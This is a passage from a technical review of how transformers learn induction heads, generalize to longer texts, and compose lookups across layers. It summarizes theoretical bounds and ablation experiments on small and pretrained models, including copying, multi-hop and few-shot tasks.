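Here $C$ is the larger of the two models' complexities and can grow exponentially with the size of the attention weights. The margin $\gamma$ measures how much more strongly the first layer attends to one nearby position than to the next best one. A previous-token head that attends sharply to one position has a large margin, so the exponent can be as low as 3.

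Izzo and colleagues apply this to a generalized induction head that finds all earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens and averages over what followed them. They calculate heuristically that a training length of $\varepsilon^{-\Theta(k^2)}$ is enough. The exponent grows with the square of $k$, so matching two tokens instead of one can roughly quadruple it.

In this two-layer model, only the local position scores in the first layer grow with the logarithm of the length. The matching scores in the second layer stay bounded, so the dilution argument still applies to them. The model can therefore approximate the generalized induction head only on texts where matches remain common, not on texts with one match among millions of tokens.

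Izzo and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on this task. For a given training length, the test loss rose with the test length, then levelled off. Longer training sequences lowered the plateau, while larger vocabularies and larger $k$ raised it. These trends are in the direction the theory predicts, but the bound assumes that a learner has already found a model that fits every short input, and gradient descent might not find one.

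### A few long texts or many short ones

A learner normally sees only a sample of the possible training texts. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) therefore derives a joint bound for the length $K$ of the training texts and their number $N$.

They study transformers that have no position codes and compute with numbers of fixed, limited precision. Such a model behaves like a machine that moves through a finite set of states and never returns to one it has left. The same is true of a machine that compares the learned model with the target and stops in a special state when they disagree. If the comparison machine's longest chain of state changes has length $C$, any disagreement appears on some text of at most $C$ tokens, so a learned model that matches the target on all texts up to that length also matches it on all longer texts.

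A random text of length $C$ will rarely go through the whole chain, however. With $s$ equally likely symbols, each new symbol moves the machine forward with probability at least $1/s$. A text of length $K$ therefore completes the chain with probability at least

$$a(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials. With high probability, the error on texts of length $K$ or more is then at most

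$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},$$

where $B$ depends mainly on the sizes of the models.

When $s = 2$ and $C = 5$, $a(K)$ is 0.03 for five-symbol texts and 0.62 for ten-symbol texts, so the bound requires about 20 times fewer of the longer texts and 10 times fewer tokens. Doubling the length again raises $a(K)$ to 0.99, which requires about a third fewer texts but about 25 per cent more tokens. Longer texts therefore help greatly until most of them show the relevant behaviour. After that, adding texts is a better use of the same number of tokens.

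The bound applies to two idealized learners. One picks any model that fits all the training texts. The other draws random weights until it finds a set that fits, which favours solutions that many weight settings can produce. Neither learner uses gradient descent, and the constants are too large for the bound to give realistic numbers.

Henry and colleagues compared the predictions with ordinary training on three families of tasks. In the induction family, $IH_k$, the texts consist of $k$ different symbols. At every position, the model has to output yes or no for each symbol, depending on whether that symbol has followed the current one at least once earlier in the text. At the second "a" in *a b a c*, the answer is yes for "b" and no for the others.

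They used the Adam optimizer to train two-layer transformers on $IH_5$ to $IH_8$. Each layer had one head that could attend only to the previous token and one that could attend to all earlier tokens. Larger alphabets required more and longer training texts. In another experiment, on $IH_7$, they varied the number and length of the training texts and tested on texts five times as long. The runs that reached 75 per cent accuracy with the least training typically used fewer, longer texts, as predicted. The size of the trained model mattered less than the bounds suggest.

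To match the theory, Henry and colleagues kept only models with perfect training accuracy, so their results don't show how often normal training produces a model that works on longer contexts.

The longer tests are also easier than they look. $IH_7$ has 49 possible pairs, and after 500 random tokens only about one text in 600 is missing at least one of them. Once every pair has appeared, the right answer is yes for every symbol. Late positions therefore test whether the model can keep giving that answer rather than find one rare pair among many distractors.

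### Copying long strings

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) tested models on a harder task, reproducing an entire random string. They first proved that a two-layer transformer can do this by searching the original string for the last $n$ tokens it has written and copying the token that follows them. The transformer's error is at most the probability that the string contains a repeated run of $n$ tokens. For a string of $L$ tokens drawn uniformly from an alphabet of $D$ tokens, this probability is below $L^2 D^{-n}$.

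With 26 letters, only about 0.3 per cent of 50-letter strings contain a repeated run of four letters, but about two thirds of 1,000-letter strings do. A model trained on the shorter strings could therefore learn a lookup that matches runs of four, which would work nearly perfectly in training but become ambiguous at greater lengths, even if the model's position codes and attention work well. Matching runs of six would reduce the share of 1,000-letter strings with a repeated run to below 0.4 per cent.

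This also explains how random strings can be easier to copy than the theory of Huang and colleagues might suggest. Their negative result covers arbitrary strings of unlimited length, but long runs seldom repeat in random strings of moderate length. When Jelassi and colleagues duplicated runs, copying failed once the runs were too long, which supports the idea that the trained models use such a lookup.

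One experiment compared transformers with models that compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size, including Mamba, a state-space model, and the LSTM, an older recurrent network. Each model trained on strings of up to 50 tokens until it copied them perfectly, and was then tested on strings of up to 1,000 tokens. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. The best transformer used a position scheme in which some heads attend only to a short window and others attend to the whole text without position information. It worked well even beyond the total context size used in training.

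The score counts a string as correct only if every token is right, which exaggerates the effect of length. A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each token, and independent errors, would copy 95 per cent of 50-token strings correctly but only 37 per cent of 1,000-token strings. A gradual decline can therefore occur even if the copying circuit works equally well at every length, but this effect can't explain the sudden drop to zero.

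Limited memory doesn't fully explain why Mamba failed just beyond 50 tokens either. A model with a fixed memory must eventually fail as strings get longer, because it can't reproduce more bits than it stores, and a random string of 1,000 letters contains about 4,700 bits. But Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Mamba probably failed because it had learned a way of storing strings that suited only the training lengths.

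State-space models may still do well on an induction task, which can require much less memory. If there is only one trigger, the model has to remember only its successor, however long the text. But it must recognize which token to store. In S6, the state-space component of Mamba, the size of each memory update depends on the current token alone:

$$\Delta(k) = \zeta(W_D\, u(k)),$$

where $u(k)$ is the token's embedding and $\zeta$ a function that keeps the result positive. In "Barack Jones", however, "Jones" matters because of the token before it.

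Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, instead make the update depend on the stored state, which can contain information about "Barack". They report near-perfect accuracy on the induction-head task with about a hundredth of the parameters and training sequences that S6 needed. State-dependent updates make it easier to learn what to store, but they don't remove the memory limit on copying whole strings.

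## Unseen combinations of learned operations

An induction head that works on new tokens and in long texts still performs only one lookup. In a two-hop lookup, such as from "Barack" through "Jones" to "Lima", the model has to pass the result of the first lookup to the second. Other tasks require a model to combine operations it learned separately, such as replacing symbols and reordering them. A model may also have to combine facts stored in its weights, with no earlier text to search.

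Most lookup experiments test new pairings of tokens but use the same number of lookups as in training. A model could do well on such a test and still fail on a longer chain of lookups.

### A two-hop lookup through the layers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on chains of this kind. A short sequence in their format, with two chains, would be

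*Barack Jones Angela Silva Jones Lima Silva Porto Barack*

The tokens come in pairs, the last token is the query, and the answer is "Lima".

The first layer works as a previous-token head, so position 2 holds "Jones" plus a copy of "Barack", and position 6 holds "Lima" plus a copy of "Jones".

In the second layer, the query at position 9 matches the copy of "Barack" at position 2 and copies "Jones" into its own vector. An ordinary induction head would now predict "Jones", but here "Jones" is only an intermediate result that links the two pairs.

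In the third layer, position 9 searches for "Jones", finds the copy at position 6 and outputs "Lima".

The second layer has to write "Jones" at position 9 because the third layer computes its query from the vector at that position. It also has to write it in a subspace that the third layer reads. The third layer's score for position $s$ contains the term

$$\big(W^2_{OV}\, e(\text{Jones})\big)^\top\, W^3_{QK}\, W^1_{OV}\, e(z_{s-1}),$$

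so three matrices have to fit together, compared with two in an ordinary induction head. The third layer must also ignore the original "Barack", which is still part of the same vector. Otherwise it would attend to position 2 again and return "Jones".

### Guessing before chaining

Guo and colleagues used five chains per sequence and a vocabulary of 30 tokens, which they reassigned for every sequence so the model couldn't memorize the answers. The model first learned to guess among the five possible end tokens, which gives about 20 per cent accuracy. After about 800 steps, it abruptly learned to answer correctly nearly every time.

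To guess this way, the model has to distinguish end tokens from bridges. "Jones" and "Lima" both appear second in a pair, but "Jones" also appears first in another. In the second layer, each second token collects all the first tokens before it. The third layer then counts the second tokens positively and the collected first tokens negatively. "Jones" cancels out, while "Lima" and the other end tokens remain.

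To study the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the circuit for chaining to three trainable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, one for each layer. The attention on the correct token in each layer is

$$w_1 = \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + N}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1} + 2N}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2} + 2N},$$

where $N$ reflects the context length. The third layer's matching signal is proportional to $w_1 w_2$, so it is very weak until both earlier layers work. With $N = 20$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0$, even $\gamma = 10$ puts only 2.5 per cent of the attention on the right answer. Once $w_1$ and $w_2$ are close to 1, the same $\gamma$ puts 99.8 per cent there.

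In simulations, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, and then all three numbers grew together. The chaining circuit can therefore produce an abrupt jump by itself. Guo and colleagues also conclude that guessing causes the slow early progress in the full transformer. The evidence for this is weaker because they built the reduced model without guessing.

Llama2-7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, answered two-hop questions about invented names correctly when the prompt contained one chain, but divided its probability about evenly between two possible answers when the prompt contained two. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, the model gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains, so it was not guessing. However, the questions still required only two hops.

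### One hop per layer or doubling

A circuit that performs one hop per layer needs $k+1$ layers for $k$ hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, with one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension. For 16 hops, this means 6 layers instead of 17. If a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, no transformer of limited width can do much better.

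The model needs fewer layers because every position performs lookups at the same time. In the sequence *Jones Lima Barack Jones Barack*, for example, the "Jones" at position 4 retrieves "Lima" in the second layer, while the last "Barack" attends to position 4. In the third layer, the last "Barack" attends to position 4 again and retrieves "Lima", now stored there. The next layer can then jump two hops to a position that already stores the result of two more, for a total of four.

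Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with a number at the start giving the number of hops. The largest number of hops that the models learned roughly doubled with each added layer:

| Layers | Hops solved with small error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | up to 2 |
| 4 | up to 4 |
| 5 | up to 8 |
| 6 | up to 16 |

The attention maps resembled the construction in the proof. On four-hop questions, the second and third layers of the four-layer model attended one hop back, and the fourth layer attended two hops back. On 16-hop questions, where the model got 61 per cent of tokens wrong, its later layers followed no clear hop pattern. These comparisons are correlational, but the match between depth and number of hops supports them.

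Trained on only 3,000 of the roughly $10^{47}$ possible sequences, or about 180 for each number of hops, the models did nearly as well as with unlimited data. But training included every number of hops from 0 to 16, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could handle a number of hops it wasn't trained on.

With just 1,000 training sequences, most models overfitted. The six-layer model still did much better than the four-layer one on three-hop questions, and it appeared to take one hop per layer instead of doubling. The small model of Guo and colleagues also learned to take one hop per layer, but their task had only two hops, where doubling saves no layers.

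Both methods have a problem with longer chains. Each layer has its own key-query matrix, so a network that has learned to match in the third layer must learn to do so separately in the fourth, even though these parts of the circuit are similar. A model trained on two hops may have the layers for a third hop, but nothing in its training has made them perform it.

### Why long chains need shorter ones in the training data

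Wang, Nichani and colleagues studied how a transformer learns such layers in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025). Their task alternates between mappings given in the input and hidden mappings that the model must store. In one of their examples, a text states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model must supply the missing fact that a quarterback plays football.

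In the formal version, each mapping rearranges $N$ elements. With $\sigma_i$ for the mappings in the input and $\pi_i$ for the hidden ones, the answer for a starting element $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots \sigma_1(\pi_1(x)) \cdots)).$$

The input mappings change between examples, while the hidden ones stay the same. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can compute the answer by doubling.

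Training only on full-length chains, however, is very inefficient. A learner that knows the first hidden mapping but not the others still can't predict the final answer better than chance, so partial progress doesn't reduce the error. Wang and colleagues used this idea to prove a lower bound for learners that use only noisy averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent. Such a learner needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows like $N^{\Omega(k)}$, even though roughly $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to determine the hidden mappings.

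A curriculum, which moves from easier to harder examples, avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues train first on one-fold chains, then on two-fold ones, then on four-fold ones and so on. The answer to a one-fold question about element $j$ in block $i$ is $\sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$. This value appears once in each block of the input, but only in block $i$ is it always at the same place, $\pi_i(j)$. Averaging over many inputs cancels the other places, so a gradient step stores the links

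$$W^1_{KQ} \propto \sum_{i,j} e(i, \pi_i(j))\, e(i,j)^\top$$

apart from a centering term. This is an associative memory that contains the hidden mappings. The next layer can now learn to combine two one-fold results, and each later layer doubles the length again.

This provably works with on the order of $k^4 N^6$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling $k$ multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square an exponential requirement such as $N^k$. The trained model answers correctly for every possible set of input mappings. With 16 mappings of 5 elements there are about $2 \times 10^{33}$ such sets, so the guarantee doesn't depend on having seen similar inputs.

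The same guarantee holds if all the chain lengths are mixed from the start. While one layer still attends evenly to everything, the next layer receives no useful signal, so the layers learn in order.

The proof assumes fixed value matrices and a separate output for each layer, but an experiment with a more ordinary transformer gave a consistent result. The model learned four-fold composition when trained on a mixture of 100,000 one-, two- and four-fold examples, but not when trained only on four-fold examples.

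These results explain how short chains help a model learn long ones, but the long chains are also in the training data. A three-fold question would be a better test of new combinations, because the model has learned the one- and two-fold parts but no layer has learned to join them into a three-fold answer.

### Combining functions with and without written steps

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, withheld some combinations of functions from training. Each input lists five functions and six symbols, and the model must apply the functions in order to the symbols. In most experiments, the functions are bijections, which replace each symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five positions has four functions of its own plus the identity, which changes nothing, so there are 21 different functions and $5^5 = 3{,}125$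 combinations.

The model either writes the result after each function or gives only the final answer. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 100,000 examples from a limited set of combinations and tested it on the rest:

| Functions | Output | Combinations in training | Performance on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bijections | Every step | 21 single functions only | Fails |
| Five bijections | Every step | 30 to 100 of 3,125 | Almost perfect |
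| Five bijections | Final answer only | 2,000 of 3,125 | Fails |
| One bijection, one reordering | Final answer only | 250 of 625 | Generalizes |

The number of similar combinations in training can't explain why the model did better with written steps than with direct answers. When 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations are in training, a withheld combination has on average about 13 trained neighbours that differ from it in just one function, yet the model still failed when it had to answer directly. With written steps, training on 100 combinations was enough, although a withheld combination then has fewer than one such neighbour on average.

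Written steps make a new combination easier because the model applies one familiar function at a time to the string just before it, rather than all five at once. With 100 random training combinations, each function appears about 20 times in its slot, so training includes plenty of examples of every step.

To answer directly, the model has to carry out all the functions within its layers. If it learns to apply $F$ in an early layer and $G$ in a later one, it can compute $G$ after $F$, but to compute $F$ after $G$ it needs another copy of $F$ in a layer after $G$'s. Alternatively, it can memorize one table for each trained combination, since any sequence of bijections is itself a bijection. Ramesh and colleagues proved that there is a transformer that can combine the functions directly, but training didn't produce one.

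A bijection and a reordering are easier to combine because the bijection changes the symbols and the reordering changes their positions. The two operations can use separate information, and applying them in either order gives the same result. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this is why the model could combine them without writing intermediate results.

The failure after training on single functions is more surprising. The model had seen every function, but never one function applied to the result of another. With just ten true combinations added to its training data, it generalized to nearly all the others that kept the functions in their usual slots. None of the training sets produced full generalization to the set of about 4.1 million combinations in which functions could appear in any slot. The model had therefore partly tied each function to the slot where it learned that function.

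In a one-layer model, the current symbol attended to the name of the next function and to the symbol that function acts on. In deeper models, a probe of each layer's predictions showed that accuracy rose mainly after feed-forward layers. Attention therefore seems to select the function, and a feed-forward layer seems to apply it. Ramesh and colleagues compare the selection to an induction head, but in their construction the selection uses positions rather than matching tokens. They didn't intervene on this circuit in their main experiments, so its exact role is less certain than the accuracy results.

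Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this kind of generalization in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. If each task consists of $T$ operations chosen from $D$ possibilities, there are $D^T$ tasks, but training on about $D$ of them can be enough to generalize to all of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 possible operations and 5 steps, that is roughly tens of training tasks for 100,000 possible ones. They also observed such generalization in transformers that infer the task from examples and write out intermediate steps, including on sparse parity, where the model must determine whether an even or odd number of selected bits equal 1.

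### Writing out a chain of lookups

An induction head could also use written steps to follow a chain. After finding "Jones", the model writes it at the end of the text, making it the current token, and the same head can then find its successor. The model could therefore reuse a single learned circuit for any number of hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of limited size needs at least $k$ written tokens to perform $k$ hops.

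But the written token may not contain enough information. In their example, *b a e b c a b e b d e a*, the first hop from the final "a" leads to the "b" at position 7. The second hop goes to the latest "b" before position 7 and leads to the "c" after it. If the model writes only "b" at the end and applies an ordinary induction head, which copies the token after the latest match, it finds the "b" at position 9 and outputs "d". The written steps must therefore also record the position, unless each token in the text has only one possible successor.

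### New tasks built from familiar coefficients

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used arithmetic tasks of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29,$$

where the numbers wrap around to 0 after 28. The pair $(a,b)$ defines a task, so there are 841 tasks in total. The model sees up to 32 examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and has to infer the task from them.

Models began to solve withheld tasks when training included about 256 of the 841 tasks. They learned two methods. The simpler one, ratio matching, uses an earlier example whose input is a multiple of the new input. If $(1,2)$ gives 12, then $(3,6)$ must give $3 \times 12 = 36$, which is 7 modulo 29. This resembles the induction head's matching step, but the model rescales the earlier answer instead of copying it.

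Modular regression combines several examples. If $(1,2)$ gives 12 and $(1,0)$ gives 2, then their sum $(2,2)$ gives 14. Two examples are enough if neither is a multiple of the other. Ratio matching would cover only about 29 per cent of inputs after ten random examples. Two-layer models relied on ratio matching even with many examples, while four-layer models switched to modular regression and became nearly perfect on new tasks.

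The internal evidence fits these methods. One head in the two-layer model gathered the numbers within each example and arranged them in circles, a useful representation for modular arithmetic. Another head compared the current example with earlier ones. These patterns were less regular in models trained on fewer tasks, which also failed on new tasks.

The choice of training tasks probably helped. He and colleagues picked them in groups of four that formed rectangles in the grid of coefficients, so different tasks shared values of $a$ or $b$. They also used the same inputs for all tasks in a batch. When they drew the batches independently, the models couldn't learn any of the tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses a similar design and explains that changing one coefficient at a time lets the model build on structure it has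 already learned.

A withheld task may therefore combine two coefficients that each appeared in several training tasks. Still, the switch to modular regression is evidence that the model relies on more than having seen each coefficient, because this method doesn't depend on which coefficients the model has seen. A stricter test would withhold every task with a particular value of $a$. The experiment also doesn't quite test whether the model can combine separately learned operations, since multiplication and addition were never separate training tasks.

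More layers didn't always improve generalization. In a six-layer model trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell during training, which He and colleagues attribute to competition from memorization. The four-layer model balanced generalization and memorization better.

### Facts stored in the weights

When a chain of facts appears in the text, the previous-token head writes "Jones" next to "Lima" once, and all later layers can use that copy. But a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that contain it.

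*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) gives the example of a question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The model has to recall first that the singer is Stevie Wonder, then that his mother is Lula. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), standard transformers typically retrieve such facts in their early layers. If the fact about the mother is stored only there, the model may not have identified the singer in time to use it, and would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer. The same difficulty arises in applying $F$ after $G$ when $F$ sits in an earlier layer.

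Several studies have found that models recall stored facts one after another. Guo and colleagues cite *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) as an example. But the second step often fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models can answer two questions separately and still fail when the questions are combined. Even when a model has retrieved the intermediate entity, its higher layers often don't use it.

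A model could correctly name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" without chaining two facts. If "Superstition" and "Lula" often appear in the same documents, the model could link them directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by teaching models invented facts. For some sets of facts, training includes both the single facts and the combined question, which gives the model a chance to learn how to chain them. For the others, training includes only the single facts, and the test asks the combined question. The model then can't have learned the answer from seeing the two facts together.

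One possible remedy is to use the same weights in several layers, so that a fact stored once is available at every step. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* notes that earlier work achieved correct reasoning on unseen combinations with such models, after training them far beyond the point where they fit the training data. This delayed generalization is known as grokking. The paper found that models followed the same reasoning path on familiar combinations before and after grokking, and it interprets grokking as gradually connecting memorized facts to that existing path. It also found that grokking doesn't always produce a general circuit for chaining, and that such a circuit can form without grokking.

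## Evidence from pretrained language models

Researchers who train a small transformer on synthetic data know exactly what its training data contains. Developers of large language models often don't publish their training data, so researchers can rarely be certain that an input is new to the model. They can still write inputs that are very unlikely to occur in training, disable the model's induction heads and measure how much worse it performs on them.

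Song and colleagues did this with eight models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier. To find the induction heads, they gave each head the same kind of prefix-matching score that Aoyama and colleagues used, measured on 100 sequences of 25 random tokens repeated once. They then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total in Llama2-7B, by setting their attention weights to zero. As a control, they disabled 50 random heads instead, with five different random choices.

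### Ordinary names and arbitrary symbols

In one task, the model reads that Anna and Matthew went to the station, and has to complete "Anna gave a basketball to" with "Matthew". The symbolized version replaces the names with arbitrary strings such as "&^". In another task, the prompt contains 20 examples that sort things into sports, plants and animals, and the model has to sort one more. The symbolized version replaces the three category names with symbols, so the model has to infer from the examples which symbol stands for animals.

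The models did nearly as well without their induction heads with ordinary words, but with symbols, disabling these heads lowered accuracy far more than disabling random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorized facts for familiar prompts and combine facts with induction heads for unfamiliar ones.

This explanation fits the category task, because a model can know from training that a tulip is a plant. It fits the other task less well, because no stored fact determines that Matthew gets the basketball, so the model has to find his name in the sentence in both versions. The model may have other heads that pick out names but don't work on symbols. Induction heads alone don't solve this task either, because the last token is "to", and a textbook induction head would match the earlier "to" in "went to the station" and copy "the".

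The symbols are also made of ordinary characters, for which the models have well-trained embeddings. The test therefore covers familiar tokens in an unfamiliar role. It does not test tokens absent from the training data.

The results were similar when the models had to copy a list of words in capitals. In Pythia models with 36 million to 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell steadily as Song and colleagues disabled more induction heads.

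### Arithmetic problems

They also tested three Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in ordinary language. Each prompt contained ten problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem. For the symbolized version, they turned 12 of the problems into templates and filled in random numbers, with symbols for the people and objects. In the two largest models, they disabled up to 250 heads, again about 5 per cent of the total:

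| Model and problems | All heads active | 250 induction heads disabled | 250 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama2-70B, symbolized | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-70B, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-70B, symbolized | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The symbolized problems have higher scores to begin with because Song and colleagues built them from problems that the smaller Llama2-7B had already solved.

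Unlike in the language tasks, accuracy dropped sharply on ordinary problems as well as symbolized ones. Llama3-70B showed some sign of a difference between the two. With 150 induction heads disabled, it still solved 86 per cent of the ordinary problems but only 61 per cent of the symbolized ones. In Llama2-70B, however, disabling 50 heads reduced accuracy by about 31 per cent on ordinary problems and 22 per cent on symbolized ones, relative to the original accuracy. The ordinary test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

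So models seem to need induction heads when they have to copy something from the text, not just when the input is unfamiliar. A worked solution reuses numbers from the question and from earlier steps, and the model can't get these numbers from its weights even when every word is familiar. Song and colleagues also suggest that the models need to copy intermediate results. But some of the loss in accuracy could simply be due to the scoring, because an answer counted only if it followed a special marker that the models had to copy from the examples.

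### One subspace for many heads

A large model has many previous-token heads and induction heads, spread over different layers. Song and colleagues propose that these heads pass information through a shared subspace, which they call a common bridge representation. Ideally, the subspace match described earlier for one pair of heads would hold for every pair involved in a task, so any of the induction heads could read what any of the previous-token heads writes.

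If this is right, a model's induction heads should be roughly interchangeable. When Song and colleagues shuffled the key-query matrices among these heads, the probability of the correct token in a copying task fell only slightly. It fell much more when they replaced the matrices with those of random heads.

They also tested the subspace directly. They estimated it from the strongest key directions of the induction heads, using 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 5 per cent of the dimensions in other models. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, every attention score splits into two parts:

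$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = x_t^\top W_{QK} V V^\top x_s + x_t^\top W_{QK}\,(I - VV^\top)\, x_s.$$

In the quarter of heads with the highest induction scores, researchers kept either only the part inside the subspace or only the part outside it. When copying random segments, the models lost a little accuracy with only the inside part and most of it with only the outside part.

The loss from removing the subspace is weak evidence that heads share it, since removing a head's strongest key directions would probably damage it even if each head had its own subspace. Stronger evidence is that the models still copied well when many heads had to use the same few dimensions. But the tokens came from the ordinary vocabulary, so the shared subspace might still fail on new tokens with nearly identical embeddings, like the unused tokens in Gemma 3.

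### Stored facts against the context

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorized. One such prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for Poland's capital. Pairing 248 countries with false capitals gave about 63,000 prompts. Their main models were from the Pythia family, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurred in it.

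The models gave the memorized answer more often when the country was common in the training text. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave it more often. This agrees with Wang and Sato's additive formula, in which a stronger entry in the global table is harder to overturn. However, the models were less likely to copy a false capital when that city was common. The formula would suggest the opposite if common cities start with higher stored scores. A possible reason is that the model strongly associates a common city, such as London, with another country.

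Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that raised the logit of one answer relative to the other. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found a "memory head" that promoted the true capital. When they multiplied its value vector by $-0.7$, the model copied its answer from the prompt 86 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent, and gave the memorized answer 4 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent. Strengthening a head that promoted the copied answer had a much smaller effect.

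The negative factor makes the memory head push against the answer it normally supports. The experiment shows that one head can steer the model, but not that the model normally depends on it this much. The head also mostly promoted geographical words. With the same settings on facts from other fields, the model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from context, and more invalid ones, so the head isn't a general switch between memory and context.

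Attention heads can make a model more likely to state a stored fact without retrieving that fact themselves. According to *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), two heads in the smallest GPT-2 model attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit. Disabling both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. The same head can also support copying in one task and recall in another. *Competition of Mechanisms* lists head 0 in layer 10 among those that strongly promote the false answer, but *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that this head helps the model recall real capitals by carrying the country's name to the final position.

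### Induction heads and function-vector heads

More recently, researchers have questioned whether induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning. In a typical few-shot task, the prompt contains ten English words with their German translations, and the model has to translate another word. The answer may not be in the prompt, so copying isn't enough.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

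In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Disabling the top induction heads therefore also disables some heads that represent the task.

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

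The result depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as model size increased.

This is compatible with the results on symbolized prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, and Song and colleagues also found that models could sort things into familiar categories without induction heads. When the categories are arbitrary symbols, the model has to get the answer from the prompt. But Song and colleagues didn't exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so the loss of those heads may account for some of the drop they attribute to induction.

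In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no induction head started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

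### When removing a head is misleading

A head can matter even if removing it has no effect, because another head may supply the same information. Disabling both would then break the model. Olsson and colleagues warn that the effects of removing several heads don't simply add up. Yin and Steinhardt disabled up to 20 per cent of all heads, which makes it less likely that the remaining heads compensated but doesn't rule it out.

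If removing a head has a large effect on a task, the trained model uses that head for something in the task, but not necessarily for matching and copying. A large effect can also arise because setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Yin and Steinhardt therefore replaced each head's output with its average, and they found similar results when they used zeros instead.

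The in-context learning score can also be misleading, because it can rise when a model's predictions get worse. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at token 50 and 3.5 at token 500, an improvement of 0.5. If disabling some heads raises these losses to 4.6 and 3.9, the improvement grows to 0.7, even though both losses are higher. This is probably why Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning.

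When the training data are unknown, removing induction heads can't establish that the model is generalizing. The data may have included similar symbol puzzles, in which case the heads would be just as necessary. Removing heads also can't explain why training produced them. Finding that out requires changing the training.

### Copying layers during training

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a depth-grown model and a looped model with an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters. The depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them, after which the copies train separately. The looped model applies the same block of layers more than once. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

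Duplication spread early induction heads through the grown model. Its 12 strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from just two of those heads, which were already strong before the first duplication.

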